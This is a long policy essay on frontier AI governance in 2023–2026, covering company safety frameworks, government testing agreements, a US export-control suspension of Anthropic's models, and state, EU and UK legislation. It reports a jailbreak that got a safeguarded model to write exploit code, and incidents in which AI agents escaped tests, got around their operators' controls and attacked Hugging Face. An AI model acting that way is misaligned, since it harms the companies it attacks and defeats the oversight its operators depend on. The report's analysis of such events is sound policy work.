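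Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification for their changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024 with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks to justify releasing a model. In February 2025 xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications. In August xAI also dropped the numerical thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The timing looks bad for xAI, though a company can have legitimate reasons to abandon a threshold.

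Some companies now keep a document written for regulators separate from their broader voluntary promises, which lets them revise the promises without changing that document. Anthropic published such a document in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May that covers new requirements in California and the EU.

### How governments react to a missed promise

No government appears to have penalised a company for missing a White House or Seoul commitment. The 2023 White House pledges were not monitored, so the White House had no official finding of a breach to act on. The British government last updated its page on the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, to add signatories. The frameworks were due shortly afterwards, so the page doesn't list the companies that missed the deadline. METR, a nonprofit, has kept that list.

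Legislators have reacted indirectly, by making some of the promised documents compulsory. Mistral, for example, has no public framework but has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the AI Office. The office may therefore already have a document that Mistral promised to the public.

Governments have reacted faster to new capabilities than to missed promises. In May 2026, after the disclosure of Anthropic's Mythos model, the White House considered a working group to oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). But Anthropic had not broken a promise in this case. Aguirre objected that one company alone had decided whether to release the model.

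## Government testing of AI models and the power to hold back a release

A government that doesn't want to leave release decisions to companies needs both experts who can test a model and the legal power to stop its release. Britain and the United States began hiring such experts in 2023. In June 2026 the US government used export law to hold back a model, even though its own testing centre was tiny.

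### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's started as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute cannot ban or license models. Ministers announced the taskforce shortly before the pause letter came out, so the letter can't have caused it. The taskforce's original job was as much to build up British AI as to make AI safe, and the warnings of that spring may well have pushed it towards safety.

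The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the summit. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It continued after the repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Both bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. In June the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new mandate to make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for national security risks, evaluate foreign systems and resist what the administration saw as burdensome regulation abroad. The British institute changed less than its new name suggests, and still funds work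 on alignment. The American name change better reflects policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as shifting from AI safety to AI security.

Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024, and Japan, South Korea and Canada have comparable bodies. Like the British institute, they mainly test AI models and do research.

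### How a testing agreement works

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the arrangement.

In government testing, an AI company gives evaluators access to a model before its public release, and they may test it again afterward. Companies often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product mostly measures how well the safeguards work. To learn what someone could do after stealing or jailbreaking the model, evaluators need a version without safeguards.

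The tests cover capabilities that matter for national security. Experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use information that they couldn't show to a company.

CAISI then gives the company feedback, and the company decides what to do with it. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and nothing it describes would require a company to delay a release, however bad the test results.

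The public learns little about government testing of AI models. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not released. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on one model from each company. But CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

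### The executive order of 2 June 2026

After Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, officials considered reviewing new models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and that the draft Trump dropped in May would have given the government 90 days.

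The US order signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is voluntary for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days, and then work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get the model early.

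JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as the period before public release. In the order's text, the 30 days are counted from the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer.

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that tended to evade its operators, would not qualify for that reason alone. The order covers a narrower range of dangers than the extinction statement or the employees' letter. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order has no dedicated funding and could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

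Critics disagreed about whether the executive order did too much or too little. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, objected to what companies could still release. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

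The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the government had held back the release of two companies' models without using the framework.

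### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

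The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Despite Fable's safeguards, they had found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

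David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models on the market could find them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government published no evidence against the results.

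The US government and the British institute both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, yet the department suspended the model three days after its release on the basis of an outside report. Anthropic says CAISI later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, which benefits from this finding, is the only public source for it.

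On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone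 could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first two measures.

### GPT-5.6

The government used a softer form of this power with OpenAI's new model series, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company did this at the government's request and planned a wider release within weeks. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*, relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the concerns came from the offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

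OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*).

The government sent Anthropic an order and, two weeks later, sent OpenAI a request, when OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a company that refused. The table compares the methods available to the government that summer.

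| Method | Could the company refuse? | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | Yes | That the agreement existed, and a total number of evaluations |
| Framework under the June order | Yes, on paper | The order, but not the framework |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | No, short of going to court | Nothing official until the controls ended; Bloomberg published the letter after four days |
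| Request to OpenAI | Yes, at the risk of an order | OpenAI's account |

### Why export law was a poor fit

Export controls restrict what can leave the country and who can have it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those usually concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

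It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to people from every country.

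The government's best reply is probably that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the rules don't treat handing over a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

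Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis more plausible. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some hacking tools, so a few of a model's answers might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

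Even if the order was lawful, export law was not written for AI safety. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while the company's foreign researchers could not have worked on the fix. Export law would also do little about a model that escaped from a test and attacked a company in the same country, as OpenAI's agents did in July. When Commerce lifted the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a review of "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods ending up with the wrong user (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

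Trump's order of 2 June stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The letter of 12 June did not legally contradict the order, because Commerce relied on a different law. But a developer who had read the order had little reason to expect a licence requirement ten days later.

### Secrecy, disruption and the case for speed

The sudden loss of access affected companies well beyond Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call the suspended models, directly or through other suppliers. Customers who build on American models now have to plan for another suspension without notice.

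Five Democratic senators argued in August that this uncertainty could push customers towards Chinese models. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June suspension, though that is weak evidence of what customers did. The stronger point is that the delay may have done little for security, since two evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 delay that the administration was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

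The senators asked the administration nine questions, including what standard a model must fail, who decides, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. Without answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. Some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models. The GPT-5.6 delay suggests that Anthropic was not the only target, though OpenAI never had to withdraw a model already on sale.

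The argument for the government is that it had to act before it could be sure. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice if a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber weapons. Officials could settle the technical dispute afterwards. Congress had given them no law designed for this purpose, and attackers would have kept any useful code they got from Fable in the meantime. This is a good defence of the first few days but a weaker one of the 18-day shutdown, since the dispute concerned a handful of vulnerabilities that Anthropic could test on other models.

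Both sides accept that the government should be able to stop a release. Dario Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, and Anthropic argued in its protest that the government should use it through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

Publishing the benchmark questions could let companies train their models to pass, and might help attackers. Neither reason for secrecy applies to deadlines, appeals or the names of the officials in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups made roughly this distinction in September when they asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups included the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity as well as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They also worried about regulatory capture, because a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies.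 Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

A statute would also need competent testers, and the American centre has become weaker while the government has claimed more power over releases. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and by November it had no permanent head. The Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

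The September accord makes the centre's role less clear, because the companies that signed it will hire their own auditors. The centre still has advantages over these auditors, such as having access to classified information and taking no fee from the companies it tests.

The centre continues to work under another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it and two other federal agencies, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should stop the unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before agents resume work, and notify the government. The guidance addresses loss of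 control, which most of the calls warn about, more directly than the June order does, but it is also voluntary.

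## How voluntary promises become law

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for managing the most severe risks from its models, and no government could fine the company for ignoring it. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea and several American states have since written a similar promise into law, requiring companies to have a safety framework and act on it, but they left out some parts of the original.

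### One promise, from company policy to statute

| Step | Who it covers | Duty | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Publish a framework, and pause if safeguards fall short (a promise it dropped in February 2026) | None | September 2023 |
| Seoul pledge | Companies that signed | Publish a framework, and stop work on a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | None | Signed May 2024, frameworks due February 2025 |
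| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Act: assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents. Code: write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
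| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two thresholds as California | Publish a framework and implement it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria in a decree | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, and send the results to the science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 22 January 2026 |

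An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total number of operations is a rough measure of the computing power used to train a model. New York's legislature first based its thresholds on the cost of that computing, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that adopted California's revenue test and lowered the penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The resulting law is close to California's, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* points to a marked difference in the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

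The biggest change from the pledges is that these laws cover companies that never volunteered. Smaller developers have lighter duties. In New York, anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report on it and disclose serious incidents, but only large developers must also publish a framework, register with the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). The summaries are useful because a rule about public releases would not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

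Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a specific commitment is easier to break. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did not require the company to keep that promise. New York may have a harder time enforcing frameworks. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the governor's office lists missing reports and false statements as grounds for a penalty, but not failure to follow a framework.

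The promise to stop mostly did not become law. Neither American statute sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The European code comes closest, since its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. As in the Seoul pledge, the companies define "acceptable" themselves, but they now have to defend the definition to a regulator.

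South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, yet its law only requires companies to report to a ministry. Companies can be fined for ignoring the ministry's orders, but the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The fine would be too small to affect a frontier company's decisions, though the publicity might affect them. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

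The thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would presumptively count under the EU's threshold but not under those of California, New York or South Korea. Better training methods let companies reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless someone updates it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, which makes the EU's test less likely to become outdated.

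### What signing the European code changes

The AI Act's duties apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. The code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Signatories can use it to show that they comply, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to persuade the Commission, at least until there are formal European standards to follow.

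Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They have the same legal duties as Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance. The Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This gives the code more legal weight than the Seoul pledge, though companies are free to refuse either.

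Companies had these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for false or incomplete answers, and can test the model if the answers are insufficient.

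The first serious enforcement case will probably concern the AI agents that escaped from tests. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its powers, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before the public knew (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). The Commission later sent both companies formal questions, which they answered on 24 November. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information,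 and it has not fined anyone.

Both companies could argue that the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. A Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading the Commission would have a case, but an awkward one, because the companies made their mistakes in setting up the tests, before the Act would apply. The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. That argument is easier to make about a model already on sale than about one that only its developer has used, and the courts have yet to rule on either.

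### A federal rule that lasted less than 15 months

In the United States, companies pledged in July 2023 to share safety information with the government, among other commitments. President Biden's executive order of 30 October made this part compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their red-teaming results. They did not have to publish anything, pass a test or delay a release.

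In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of president, which shows that a pledge that suits both sides can outlast a binding rule that depends on one president. A statute would have been much harder to undo, but Congress has not passed one. Under Trump's June 2026 order on testing models, testing is voluntary for developers.

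### The dispute over state laws

With no federal statute, states began writing their own AI rules, and the administration tried to stop them. According to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI.

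Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the administration's executive order had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the federal effort, and in March 2026 six Democratic senators introduced a bill to block the order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026).

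Congress had already refused to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House (2026) nevertheless asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so its plan would have given nobody clear authority to replace the states' frontier safety laws with equivalent rules.

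The complaint about fifty different laws has some merit. A developer working across the country will have two reporting deadlines in 2027, and an Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent audits (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). But these laws differ mostly in strictness, so a company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, worried that start-ups would have to comply with many states' rules, a concern that hardly applies to frameworks that only companies with over $500 million in revenue must publish. The complaint would be much stronger if states began to impose incompatible requirements, which they could do at any time.

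Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that Congress should not stop the states from acting while passing nothing itself. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads his party's work on AI in the House, told the same hearing that there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane". The main question between them is whether states could set stricter rules than those in a federal law.

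### The federal proposals of 2026

| Proposal | What frontier developers would have to do | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | No specific duties on catastrophic risk | States could not regulate AI development |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Publish a framework, report incidents, and undergo an outside audit every six months | States could not regulate how companies build models for three years |
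| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Publish plans for severe risks, report incidents, and accept independent review | Would replace state frontier safety laws; a revision under discussion in November would override only weaker ones |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Testing, regular risk reports, outside evaluation and strong security, with a government power to block dangerous models | Congress could override states only with a law at least as strong, and only on the same subject |

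Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, far above California's, and would have given the federal testing centre $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Both the duties and the block on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) said the bill's rules on frontier models appear to draw on those of California, New York and Illinois. Two software industry groups supported the bill. Unions and consumer groups opposed the block on state laws, and the Democrats who co-chair their party's House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks.

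Its authors then split the draft into 11 bills. In July, the House science committee passed the bills assigned to it, but the safety rules went into the separate FRONTIER Act, which needed a hearing in another committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for that hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was considering moving ahead without Obernolte on a version that would let states set stricter rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January will have to start again.

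Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is stricter than the bill in one important respect, the power to block a release, and its computing threshold covers more models. It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, as in Europe, and applies only to companies that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

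In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed costs and still missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping that what they revealed would help legislators write better-targeted ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

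Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only for those risks, with protections against political favouritism. These limits would have been useful within days of publication, when the Commerce Department used export law to suspend Anthropic's own models. He adds that much stricter measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

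### Britain's missing bill

The British government promised a law on frontier AI in July 2024. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, Labour said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not include an AI bill either (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*). Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, but his government had not introduced one as of early December.

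Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister with a seat in the cabinet, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and energy and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the state doesn't forbid it to train. Copyright law also doesn't address whether a model is safe.

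On 12 October, Narayan (2026) sounded more willing, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and data centres. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Under the bill, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

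Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the amendment does too little. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies would report near misses only if they chose to. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller may prove only partly right, because the details depend on later regulations and a consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The House of Commons considered the amended bill on 24 November, and it was still in Parliament at the end of that month (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Miller says people widely credit the Hugging Face attack for the AI clause. If so, the attack moved the British government further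 within three months than three years of open letters had.

The clause falls far short of what the House of Commons business committee wants. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. The committee mainly objected that the AI Security Institute, despite its expertise, can test models only when companies cooperate.

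In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used this dependence to argue against a law. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and he said that Britain could lose access to their models if it forced the developers to accept testing (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought a country with no one to regulate was as badly off as one with all the developers and no regulation.

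Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain therefore has a fair number of delays even without an AI law, and the EU's rate is only four percentage points higher. Some of that difference may come from data protection and competition rules. These figures suggest that a binding law has a real but modest effect on releases, though we can't tell from them how companies would react to a British regulator that could stop training.

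### Do pledges prepare the ground for law?

California offers the best evidence that voluntary promises become law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Several had already done so voluntarily, which showed that the industry could comply, and Anthropic supported the bill. New York then built on California's law, and members of Congress built on both states' laws.

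The same history also supports the critics. Legislators passed roughly what the companies had volunteered, and the stricter bill failed. A pledge that defines what counts as reasonable can limit a law as well as make one possible. The promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy also took more than two years to come into force as law in California, and five months later Amodei was arguing that transparency was no longer enough.

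Britain's institute gets access to models because companies agree to it, and ministers now cite the danger of losing that access as a reason not to legislate. Companies don't need to make any threat, because the more useful voluntary testing becomes, the more a minister could lose by making it compulsory. The United States has a similar problem with its voluntary testing agreements, although it has more bargaining power because many of the leading developers are American.

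It is hard to tell whether legislators would have acted sooner without the pledges. Opponents of SB 1047 had many reasons, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if no company had promised anything. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first White House commitments, so a government can legislate without waiting for a pledge. However, the Act left the details of managing severe risks to the code, whose drafters could draw on the frameworks that companies had published by then. On this evidence, pledges have influenced what the first laws contain more than whether governments pass them.

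## What the AI summits commit states to

Britain still has no law on frontier AI, but it began the main series of international summits on the subject. Governments adopted a declaration at each of the four summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The declarations are not legally binding, and none gives anyone the job of checking what a state does after endorsing it. The commitment therefore depends on the wording alone, which has become much weaker on severe risk since 2023.

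### How officials write a declaration

The host government chooses the subject and circulates a draft. Officials from the invited countries comment, and the host revises the text until enough governments are willing to endorse it. There is little left to negotiate by the time the leaders arrive.

The European Union's records for Paris are unusually detailed because the Commission needs the member states' permission to endorse even a non-binding text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 2 December 2024 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all the delegations had approved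 it by the evening of 6 February. Italy added that it might not join one of the initiatives, a platform for public interest AI, because too few details were available.

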